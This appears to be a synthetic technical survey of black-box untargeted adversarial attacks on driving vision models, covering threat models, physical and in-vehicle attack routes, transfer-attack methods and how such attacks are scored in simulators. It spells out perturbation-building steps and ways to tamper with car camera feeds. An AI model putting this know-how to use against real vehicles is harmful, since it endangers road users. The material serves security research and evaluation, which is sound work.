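# Black-box untargeted adversarial attacks on driving vision models

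## The driving system and an attacker who cannot see inside it

An adversarial attack on a driving system deliberately changes what the vehicle's camera records to make the vehicle behave wrongly. The change can be a faint pattern spread over the pixels, a poster beside the road, or a blur caused with sound. The research grew out of image classification, where computer scientists found in the mid-2010s that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. A black-box attacker works without knowing the network's weights or structure, and an untargeted attacker accepts any failure. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers alone in *SoK*. (The title, which several surveys of driving security share, is short for "systematization of knowledge", a computer-security term for a survey.) A car is harder to attack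 than a classifier because several more steps lie between the network's output and the car's behavior.

### From the camera frame to the wheels

Light passes through the camera's lens onto a grid of photosensitive elements, and a readout circuit turns the measurements into numbers. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours at each pixel, usually lowers the number of brightness levels, and may also remove noise, crop, scale or compress the image. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) trace these steps in *SoK* and complain that security research often overlooks them. A pattern painted on a road has to survive all of these steps, unlike one added to the finished image.

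The vision encoder, a neural network, condenses the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, the features. A planner turns the features into a decision, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe how the form of that decision has changed. Early networks put out a steering value, sometimes with throttle and brake. This needs little engineering between camera and wheels, but such a value is hard to check for safety before the car acts on it. Most research planners now put out waypoints, the positions that the car should reach at fixed time intervals. In the notation of *SparseDriveV2* (2026) a path is

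τ = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_T, y_T)}

with every point measured from the car. Some planners go further and give each of many candidate paths a score s(τ, o), where o is what the sensors observe, and then pick the best one:

τ* = argmax s(τ, o)

*Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) gives two reasons for the move. A single predicted path cannot show that several manoeuvres may be reasonable, and there is no alternative to compare it with. The difference could matter to an attacker, because a small error tends to bend a single predicted path slightly, while a small change in the scores can swap one path for a quite different one.

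A low-level controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Guan and colleagues warn that the choice of controller can hide a planner's weaknesses, and presumably it can also hide some effects of an attack. The vehicle then moves, and the camera takes the next frame from a slightly different place. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) write one step of this loop as y_t = A(x_t), where x_t contains all sensor data at time t and y_t contains the three control values. A camera attack replaces only the camera data in x_t and leaves any data from lidar (laser ranging), radar and satellite positioning intact.

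Engineers can build this chain in two ways. In a modular system, perception, prediction, planning and control are separate parts with readable results between them, such as boxes around other vehicles. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) further divides planning into finding a route, choosing a behaviour and computing the motion. In an end-to-end system, one training process adjusts the whole chain for the final driving behaviour, though many such systems still contain maps or object lists. End-to-end designs are no longer limited to demonstrations, as they were when *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that industry relied on modular ones. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, from 2024, replaced everything between camera and actuation with a single network, and that NVIDIA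 and Rivian have announced similar plans.

The system's design affects where an error can stop influencing how the car drives. In a modular car, an object tracker may bridge a missed detection, as Shen and colleagues note, and a missed object far ahead may make no difference to emergency braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK* that a sensor error matters only if it survives sensor fusion and the later modules and changes what the vehicle physically does. Their survey leaves out end-to-end driving, so its detailed error paths do not apply directly to end-to-end systems, though the general caution still does. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that driving agents combine the learned model with other sensors and extra control modules, and that earlier work often attacked the model alone.

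Vision-language driving models add steps between the image and the control signals. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a vision encoder whose output goes to a language model along with a text instruction. The language model produces tokens, an adapter predicts waypoints from them, and further processing turns the waypoints into control signals.

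### Any failure, or a chosen one

Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation and f the network. The perturbation budget ε limits the change at every pixel (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). With a budget of 8/255, each pixel can change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In a patch attack, the attacker may instead choose any colours, but only within a visible area such as a sticker or a billboard.

For a classifier with the true label c(x), Suya and colleagues give the two goals as

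- untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ c(x)
- targeted: f(x + δ) = ŷ, where the attacker has picked ŷ beforehand.

The targeted condition is much stricter. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong answer the attacker chose.

A steering network has no label to get wrong, only a number that almost any perturbation will change a little. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, therefore used two formulations. For the targeted goal they sorted steering angles into left, straight and right, and searched for the smallest change that moved an image into a chosen class. For the untargeted goal they solved

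minimise ‖δ‖₂ − c · (F(x + δ) − y)²

where F(x + δ) is the predicted angle, y the true one, and the constant c sets how much visible change the attacker will trade for a larger error. Squaring removes the sign, so an error to the left earns exactly as much as an equal error to the right. They had full access to the network. An attacker without it can pursue the same objective on a surrogate, a model that the attacker does have, and hope that the result transfers.

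When the model outputs text or a driving command, "wrong" needs its own definition. Wang and colleagues define R⁻ as the set of all responses that contradict the scene or break the rules, and require the attack to achieve f(x + δ) ∈ R⁻. Whether a response belongs to R⁻ depends on the situation. A sudden sharp turn is dangerous on an ordinary stretch of road but may be the best action when a pedestrian steps into the lane.

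### How much the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Of these three, knowledge has the most levels. Suya and colleagues order these levels for classifiers, and their order fits a driving system if it includes an extra level for what an attacker can learn by watching the car move.

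| What the attacker can see | In a driving system | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | How each pixel affects the planned path | White-box |
| Output scores | The score of every candidate path, or of the top few, for each submitted image | Black-box with queries |
| Final decisions | The selected path or steering value | Black-box with queries |
| Vehicle behaviour | The car's motion, after the controller has acted | Black-box, with very coarse feedback |
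| Nothing | No response to any input before the attack | Black-box, no queries |

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) argued that it was unrealistic to assume an attacker could get full scores for unlimited inputs, and they built attacks for limited queries, partial scores and labels alone. An attacker who sees only the model's decision, without scores, loses less information with a steering network than with a classifier, because a steering value is continuous and shows slight movements in the right direction that a label would not.

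Papers define "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. Shen and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who lacks the weights but may need the model's confidence scores or detailed sensor parameters. By their count, two thirds of the driving attacks published up to early 2022 were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box. *Beyond Crash* (2026), which aims to hijack a car rather than cause just any failure, applies "black-box" to a mild case in which the attacker and victim have different versions of the same planner, both with the same kind of vision encoder.

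The phrase "no access to the output" is looser still, and papers use it for three situations that differ a great deal in difficulty.

Sahu and colleagues assume the strictest black-box setting for driving, in which the attacker cannot query the model, see its outputs, or read its parameters. Their attacker seeks only to disrupt normal driving.

A weaker reading allows the attacker to watch how the car behaves. Someone at the roadside cannot read a steering value but can see whether a car brakes or drifts, and can try a different poster the next day. This feedback is slow and noisy, but an attacker who uses it to refine the poster is no longer carrying out a no-query attack.

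The remaining usage concerns attacks that never touch the driving output, because their objective lies in the features. *Off the Rails* (2026) writes such an objective for a driving planner. With φ for the encoder, the attacker maximises

‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂ − cos(φ(x), φ(x + δ))

so that the features of the disturbed image move far from the clean ones and point in another direction. The calculation needs no correct answer and no planned path, but it does need the encoder's gradients. *AdvCLIP* (2023) and *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) suppose that the attacker gets these by downloading a public encoder on which other people have built their own systems. *AdvCLIP* calls the setting "quasi-black-box". *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) says "gray-box" for a similar attacker, who holds the vision encoder of a robot-control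 model but not its language model or action module. If a car contains exactly that encoder, the attacker knows a large part of the victim. If the car contains another one, the same calculation becomes an ordinary surrogate attack with no queries.

### The no-query definition

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, give the most formal version, under the name "NoBox". The attacker

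1. knows a class of models F to which the victim belongs,
2. has a reference dataset similar to the victim's training data, and
3. can train a representative model from F.

The attacker knows nothing else about the victim and cannot query it. How much the attacker knows therefore depends on how wide F is, from the exact model if F contains only the victim to almost nothing if F contains every network of a broad type. Since the victim could be any model in F, Bose and colleagues set up a game between a generator of perturbations and the model in F that is hardest to fool. They prove that this game has an equilibrium and that perturbations from it work against the whole class. The proof assumes that the class is convex, which is not true for a fixed neural network architecture, and their experiments used small images of digits and everyday objects.

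In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) consider a more limited attacker, who cannot query the target model and has neither its training set nor a model that others trained on such a set. The attacker has at most about 20 images from the target model's domain. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them and learns nothing general. They therefore trained image-reconstruction networks, and the best variant learned to turn every image of a class into one chosen example of that class. Their attacks, each using ten face images, reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.40%.

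Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, also consider an attacker who has no access to the victim's training data or outputs, only a few samples that the victim probably classifies correctly. Their method uses the early layers of a network, which respond to simple visual structure and turn out much alike whether the network learned from a few images or from millions. Seven classifiers averaged 67% accuracy on clean images. One standard attack reduced this to 41% when aimed at the final output of a surrogate trained on few samples, and the same attack reduced it to 26% when aimed at the surrogate's early layers.

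Both results show that an attacker can do real damage with very limited means. However, both attacks were on still images and could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25 brightness levels, or about three times the upper limit of 8/255 that Sahu and colleagues set in their driving tests.

Someone attacking a car usually has more resources than Li and colleagues allow in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*. Driving datasets and complete research planners are public, and the task is common knowledge. Wang and colleagues build perturbations with CLIP, a public model that matches images to text. Their attack sends no queries, but it would still break Li and colleagues' rules. The attacker does lack the manufacturer's own training data. Suya and colleagues found no published no-query attack that assumes plentiful data only partly similar to the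 victim's, and they think this may be the most relevant case in practice.

### Three routes into the image

The most common attacks change the physical surroundings, as 63.0% of those in the survey by Shen and colleagues did. An attacker can put a pattern on a sign, road surface, vehicle or billboard, project a pattern with light, or place an unusually shaped object in the scene.

Interference with sensors, including lidar, radar and satellite positioning, accounted for another 27.8%. With cameras, an attacker may shine a laser into the lens, stick a translucent film on it, or blur the picture by using sound to disturb the image stabiliser's motion sensors. Electromagnetic signals can add coloured strips to the image between capture and processing.

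An attacker can also tamper with images after the camera captures them. Malicious software in the car can alter the frames, and Kühr and colleagues list an attack on the physical connection between the camera and the processing device. Chernikova and colleagues describe an attack through the car's internal network. Because its messages carry no authentication, one compromised control unit can send images in the camera's place.

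The way an attacker reaches the model's input limits which perturbations are possible. Applying a faint pattern to every pixel exactly as computed practically requires access to the camera feed. But an attacker who has broken into the car's computers may also be able to copy the network, and then has little reason to use a black-box attack. The assumption that the attacker makes no queries to the network is most natural for posters and for interference from outside the car, where the attacker has the least control over individual pixels.

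### Why the attacker does not simply ask

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts query-based attacks as one of the two main families of black-box attack on driving agents, alongside transfer attacks. But Wang and colleagues dismiss queries as impractical because driving systems operate in real time and attackers have limited access. With full output scores, attackers can fool many classifiers in fewer than 100 queries, which a system running at 20 frames a second would process in five seconds. Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries, or about 83 minutes at that rate, in a harder test where the attacker had to produce a chosen outcome and could see only one score. The number of queries is only part of the difficulty, because the attacker also has to submit variations of the same image and read each answer. This is hard to do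 with a moving car, whose camera never captures the same image twice and whose planner's scores are not public.

The argument is weaker against someone who can buy the car. Suya and colleagues mention an attacker who runs a model with encrypted parameters on their own hardware and can query it without limit. A car owner could come close to this with the driving computer on a workbench, if they managed to feed it images and read the commands it outputs.

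Without feedback, an untargeted goal is often the only sensible one. *AdvCLIP* adopts this goal because an attacker who does not know what task a system performs has no particular wrong answer to aim for. An untargeted attack can also succeed in more ways, since any error counts, including the one a targeted attack would seek. Crude methods such as a blur or a coloured strip may be enough, because they need not produce any particular command.

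An untargeted attacker gives up control over the consequences. Shen and colleagues distinguish safety hazards, broken traffic rules and lost mobility, as when a car stops for an obstacle that is not there. An untargeted attack may cause any of these, or only a slight wobble that the controller corrects, and an attacker who cannot query the model will not find out which until a car drives past.

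## How these attacks are scored

An untargeted attack aims to cause any failure, so researchers must first decide what counts as one. The same perturbation can look severe or harmless depending on whether the test measures a steering value, the model's answer or performance over a whole drive.

### Steering errors

For a steering network F, let dᵢ = F(xᵢ + δ) − F(xᵢ) be the change that the perturbation causes on image i, with positive values to the right. Over n images there are two averages:

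- absolute deviation: (1/n) Σ |dᵢ|
- signed deviation: (1/n) Σ dᵢ

Suppose one perturbation turns the steering 5° to the right in every image, and another alternates between 5° right and 5° left. The mean absolute deviation is 5° for both, but the mean signed deviation is 5° for the first and zero for the second. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) explain in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that errors that are unrelated from one moment to the next may only make the car weave a little, while a lasting bias in one direction leads to a crash.

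The signed average can also mislead, because a perturbation that always pushes the car towards the outside of the bend averages out to zero on a road with as many left bends as right ones. A study therefore needs both numbers. If the reference angle is the human driver's, as in the objective Chernikova and colleagues used, the network's ordinary mistakes count towards the attack's score.

Codevilla and colleagues also tried a measure meant to catch lasting bias:

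(1/|V|) Σᵢ | Σₜ (aᵢ₊ₜ − âᵢ₊ₜ) · vᵢ₊ₜ |

Here V is the set of test images, a the expert's steering angle, â the predicted one and v the speed. The inner sum runs over several consecutive frames and keeps the signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel before the absolute value is taken. The result approximates how far the car would drift. To the researchers' surprise, it predicted successful driving no better than the plain absolute error. However, their networks were making ordinary errors, and a perturbation that stays the same in every frame might well produce steadier errors.

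### Success rates and their thresholds

The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label changes, but steering is a continuous value, so success needs a threshold τ. The rate is then the share of images whose steering shifts by more than τ (|dᵢ| > τ). If a perturbation shifts the steering in four images by 2°, 4°, 6° and 12°, its success rate is 75% with a threshold of 3°, 50% with 5° and 25% with 10°. A success rate therefore means very little without its threshold. Even with one, it counts an error just above the threshold the same as a violent swerve.

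Suya and colleagues note that black-box studies of classifiers normally start from images that the model labels correctly. A driving study should likewise leave out frames on which the model fails even without an attack, or at least count them separately.

Scoring a model's text answers requires a rule for which answers count as wrong. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that phrase their advice differently, and uses CLIP's text encoder to put their answers into a common form. It defines unsafe advice separately for each scene. At a crosswalk with a pedestrian, the unsafe answers are "accelerate" and "maintain speed", and on a highway with a barrier on the right, any turn to the right is unsafe. The paper's frame-level success rate is the share of frames in which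 the patch moves the answer towards the unsafe outcome. It measures how persistent the error is, which matters because a car may filter out a brief one.

These scores have two weaknesses. A text encoder may place "brake for the pedestrian" close to "no need to brake for the pedestrian" because they share most of their words. Also, a wrong description does not always lead to a wrong command.

Studies of transfer often divide one success rate by another:

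transfer rate = success rate on the victim / success rate on the source model

The transfer rate is an attack's success rate on the victim model divided by its success rate on the source model, the one on which the attacker built the perturbation. An attack that succeeds on 80% of images on the source and 60% on the victim has a transfer rate of 0.75. So does an attack that succeeds on 20% and 15%, although it fools the victim only a quarter as often. The ratio measures how well an attack carries over to another model, but assessing the risk to the victim requires the success rate on the victim, here 60% or 15%. Fernandez and colleagues' headline transfer rates of 73–91% are ratios of this kind and could easily be misread as the share of attacks that worked.

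### Scoring a whole drive

Most studies that let a model drive use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the scores from its public Leaderboard. Route completion R is the percentage of the route's length that the car covers. The infraction penalty P starts at 1, and each violation multiplies it by a factor pⱼ. With nⱼ violations of type j,

P = Π pⱼ^nⱼ and driving score = R × P

The factors below come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, and the coefficients come from its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, which uses a different formula.

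| Violation | Factor in version 1.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Running a red light | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.8 | 0.25 |

A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 in version 1.0. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps these five factors and adds penalties for driving too slowly, for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and for taking too long over a scenario. Version 2.1 replaces the product with

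P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ · nⱼ)

where cⱼ is the coefficient. The same drive then scores 100 / (1 + 1.0 + 0.4), or about 41.7.

CARLA made this change in March 2025 because competitors had found that stopping early could raise their scores. Under version 1.0, a car that runs one red light in every tenth of the route scores 30 × 0.7³ = 10.3 points if it stops after three tenths, but only 2.8 if it finishes. Under version 2.1, the same car scores 13.6 if it stops there and 20 if it finishes. An attack that makes a poor driver stop may therefore raise its driving score under the old formula.

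Very different failures can also get the same score. A car that stops harmlessly after 35% of the route gets 35 points, the same as the car that hit a pedestrian. Off-road driving earns no credit for the distance covered, and the simulation ends if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds. An attack that sends the car straight into a field may therefore produce a very low score with hardly any listed violations. To tell these cases apart, readers need to see route completion and the individual violations alongside the total.

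The way a protocol treats slow driving can change the score by several points. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an undisturbed planner that scored 65.89 when slow driving reduced the driving score and 73.86 under a protocol that reported slow driving separately and allowed more time.

Sahu and colleagues add lane deviation, the sideways distance in metres between the car and the centre of its lane at each step. It can reveal weaving that causes no violation. Their formula drops the sign, so it doesn't distinguish drifting left from drifting right. A stationary car in the middle of its lane also gets a perfect score.

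### Recorded images and simulated drives

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded images, and its output has no effect on the next one. If a perturbation causes an error that would move the car 5 cm to the right, the next image still shows the road from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the error does move the car, and twenty such errors in a row put it a metre off course. The model may also correct the drift. An open-loop result can therefore understate or overstate an attack's effect.

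Guan and colleagues give further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. A reasonable manoeuvre often scores badly in open-loop tests because the human driver chose another, and recorded traffic does not react to the car. Closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator's physics. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that an open-loop test needs few resources and is easy to reproduce, but cannot measure how well a car recovers from a mistake.

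Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks and compared their errors on recorded images with their success at driving in CARLA. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between mean squared error and driving success had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from two side-facing cameras, probably because these resemble what a car sees once it has left the ideal path. Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them.

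For planners that predict a path, the usual open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the predicted waypoints and those the human driver followed. It predicts driving no better. Across seven planners, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the driving score, too weak to distinguish from chance. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks the predicted path against safety rules instead:

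score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. TTC covers the time left before a possible collision, C covers comfort, and EP covers progress along the route. The NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator's driving score, but across only eight planners. One very cautious planner still ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator, where it lost points for driving slowly.

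*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a less encouraging result, with a best correlation of 0.69 for a new measure it proposes. Results for object detection look better. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) put 16 detectors into the same modular system and found that every open-loop detection measure correlated highly with driving outcomes. Open-loop results may therefore predict driving outcomes better for an attack on a detector than for one on an end-to-end planner.

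All of these studies compared models that were not under attack, so they don't show how well an open-loop error caused by an attack predicts a crash. The relation could be weaker or stronger than it is without an attack. Guan and colleagues recommend at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulation where other traffic reacts, which seems sensible for attacks too.

### How much identical runs differ

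The CARLA simulator often gives different results when nothing has changed. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated scenes with cars and pedestrians and found positions up to 59 cm from the average. The variation stayed within 1 cm only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

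Small differences like these can decide whether a car crashes. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examined five combinations of simulator and driving system in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. Depending on the combination and the safety requirement, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. Tests of lane keeping alone were the most stable. Transfuser, an end-to-end agent that Sahu and colleagues attacked, gave considerably less stable results than a modular system.

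*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, has the most detailed measurements. They ran 220 short CARLA scenarios ten times each with a successor to Transfuser. The number of violations differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 scenarios had three or more different outcomes. Runs of almost every scenario began to diverge within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scene. They also tested MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a different driving agent, and outcomes varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

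Collisions with other vehicles and failures to keep up with traffic varied most in CARLA, while red-light violations hardly varied. A single chance collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect driving score from 100 to 60, even without an attack. Researchers who compare one clean run with one attacked run could easily mistake such a drop for the attack's effect.

Reporting only the worst run makes the problem larger. In driving systems that nobody had attacked, Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when they repeated each test and kept the worst result than when they ran each test once.

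### Controls for a sound test

A convincing test of an untargeted attack on a driving model needs several comparisons:

- Clean runs on the same routes show what the model does wrong anyway. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) calls them "golden runs". Under one of its attacks the car did have collisions, but in much the same places as without the attack.
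- Random noise of equal size shows whether the carefully computed pattern matters. If an attack moves most pixels by the full budget ε, the noise should also move them by ε, up or down at random. For a patch, the equivalent is an ordinary picture of the same size in the same place.
- Repeated runs of every condition, clean and noisy ones included, show how far the scores vary by chance.
- Several routes guard against a result that depends on one junction or one parked car. Sahu and colleagues used a single route of 1,130 metres.
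- A signed error is necessary for any claim that an attack pushes cars in one direction. The clean runs need one too, since the model may already drift that way, and the routes should have a balance of left and right bends.

These controls take time. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per CARLA scenario. At that rate, testing one attack on one model with ten repetitions of ten routes under clean, noisy and attacked conditions would take about 65 hours on one machine.

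### Unfair comparisons between attacks

A fair comparison of two attacks also requires that both have the same information about the victim model. Suya and colleagues found that studies of black-box attacks on classifiers often compared a new method with older ones that had less. In one example, ODS-RGF had four surrogate models and needed an average of 1,242 queries, while Square Attack had none and needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same surrogates. It first tried perturbations built on them and sent further queries only for the images on which these failed. Its average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

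Unequal computing time can also distort a comparison. Attackers usually improve a perturbation on the surrogate in many small steps, and researchers often stop every method after the same number of steps. When Suya and colleagues let one targeted method continue, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than a rival needed for 40 steps. The success rate on the surrogate is a poor guide to when to stop, because it reached 100% almost immediately while success on the victim was still rising. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time and continuing until success levels off.

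They also warn against tests that are too easy. With a large enough perturbation budget, almost every untargeted attack on an ordinary classifier succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so the attacks could not be ranked. When the budget was halved to 8/255, some fell below 60%. These figures do not apply to driving models, but the problem of unequal access clearly does. Fernandez and colleagues, for instance, built their patches by querying models, so a fair comparison with a no-query attack would have to allow those queries to both attacks or to neither.

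## Why a perturbation carries over and why its errors can lean one way

An attacker who cannot query the car has to compute the whole perturbation in advance on surrogate models and hope that the car's model responds to it in much the same way. Research on transfer mostly deals with whether that model fails at all, and whether it then steers left or right needs a separate explanation.

### Building a perturbation without queries

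The attacker first chooses surrogates, which can be public driving models, or ordinary image networks if the aim is to disturb vision in general. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 306 pairings of 18 image classifiers and found that perturbations built on VGG networks, a simple older design, transferred best. Perturbations from VGG-16 worked well on a network called Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 worked less well on VGG. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain transfer.

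A perturbation made with several surrogates usually transfers better than one made with a single surrogate. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) cites a finding that a perturbation which fools five models is more likely to fool a sixth. The surrogates should probably differ in more than their random seed, because Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, saw no benefit from up to seven classifiers that differed only in that way.

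Next the attacker chooses a loss L, a number that rises as the surrogate does worse. For a steering network this could be the squared error in the steering angle. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a slight change in each pixel affects it. Close to a given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear function:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

Under this approximation the best perturbation is δ = ε·sign(∇L(x)), which changes every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) traces the method to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed the weakness of neural networks on this locally linear behaviour on high-dimensional inputs. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixel values, and changing any one of them by one brightness level moves the steering by 0.00001°. Changing every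 value by 8 levels moves the steering by 8° if all the changes push it the same way. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.025°.

A single large step trusts the linear approximation over the whole budget. Most attacks therefore take many small steps of size α and recompute the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

Clipping keeps every pixel within the budget, but repeated steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested transfer between two copies of a classifier with different starting weights. One many-step method fooled the source model on more than 99% of images and the single-step method fooled it least often, but the ranking seemed to reverse for transfer.

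Later methods kept the small steps and added ways to avoid this overfitting. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes three of them. The first, momentum, combines each new gradient with the earlier ones, so that a peculiarity of the surrogate at one point has less influence. The second randomly transforms the image before some of the steps. The third averages the gradients over slightly shifted copies of the image, which seems especially useful against a moving car because its camera rarely records a lane marking on the same pixels twice.

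One recorded image is not enough, because the car will pass through many scenes. The attacker therefore looks for a single δ that maximises the average of

L_k(t(xᵢ + δ))

over all surrogates k, images i and transformations t, while ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The transformations stand for whatever may happen to the image on its way to the network, such as cropping or compression. Resizing belongs among them, since *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that it alone could significantly reduce transfer. For a poster, the attacker changes only the pixels that the poster covers and also averages over distances, viewing angles and lighting.

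Finally, the attacker freezes the perturbation δ. Before then, the attacker can legitimately hold out one surrogate model and choose the candidate perturbation that works best on it. Researchers who test ten perturbations on the victim model and report only the most damaging one have in effect queried the victim.

### Attacks on intermediate features

A loss based on the steering angle suits only models that steer. Lu and colleagues wanted a perturbation that would disturb many vision tasks at once, and started from the observation that objects become hard to recognise in a picture with little contrast. Their method, dispersion reduction, lowers the contrast inside the network:

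1. Pass the image through a public classifier as far as a chosen layer, and record the features a.
2. Compute their standard deviation.
3. Change the pixels slightly so that the standard deviation falls.
4. Clip the change to the budget and repeat, 100 times in most of the experiments.

The attacker needs no labels and does not have to know what task the victim performs. To explain why this works, Lu and colleagues use a simplified network whose output is y = w·a, with w as fixed weights. If y signals that the network has detected something, w and a tend to be large in the same places. Reducing the spread of a then changes y in proportion to

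−Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

which is negative whenever w and a vary together. The signal weakens, whatever it stands for.

With a budget of 16 brightness levels, perturbations built on three classifiers cut the average precision of five object detectors to 12.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 16.7 for the best rival method. Lu and colleagues also tested commercial Google services on 100 images per task. Perturbations built on VGG-16 left only 23% of the image labels unchanged, and the text service read only 4.1% of words correctly. The middle layers of the surrogate worked best, because the pixel budget limits how far the spread can fall in the early layers, and the spread is already small near the output. However, the budget is twice the 8/255 limit in the driving tests by Sahu and colleagues, and none of the attacked models steered a car.

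The phrase "attack on features" can also mean adding perturbations directly to the features inside a network, as Gupta and colleagues did. Their attacks worked on the source model but rarely on another. Dispersion reduction measures the features but changes the pixels, as any attack through a camera must.

Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with two hypothetical networks that compute the same function but arrange their internal features differently. A change to the pixels has the same effect on both networks, while a change to the features works only with the arrangement for which the attacker computed it. They suggest that for a language model with an attached vision encoder, an image is closer to an internal signal, which may be why two earlier studies could not transfer image attacks between such models. Image attacks did transfer when the models arranged their visual features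 in similar ways.

### Why another model fails too

The best-known explanation of transfer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They propose that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see and that a small perturbation can reverse. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

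E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct output, but a small perturbation can reverse the feature's correlation with that output. In driving, such a feature might be a faint texture at the road's edge that happens to appear with left bends. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses these features misleads both networks.

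To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures still did well on ordinary ones, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained such a network on ten classes of small images and got 46.8% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave all pictures of a class the same wrong label, so that anything visible in them would mislead the network, and it still reached 21.9%.

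In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied the geometry of transfer by counting how many mutually perpendicular perturbations could fool a model on one image. For simple networks that read handwritten digits, they found about 44 on average, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. For convolutional networks, which are more common in vision, the numbers fell to about 15 and 2. Even so, random mixtures of the perturbations they found fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

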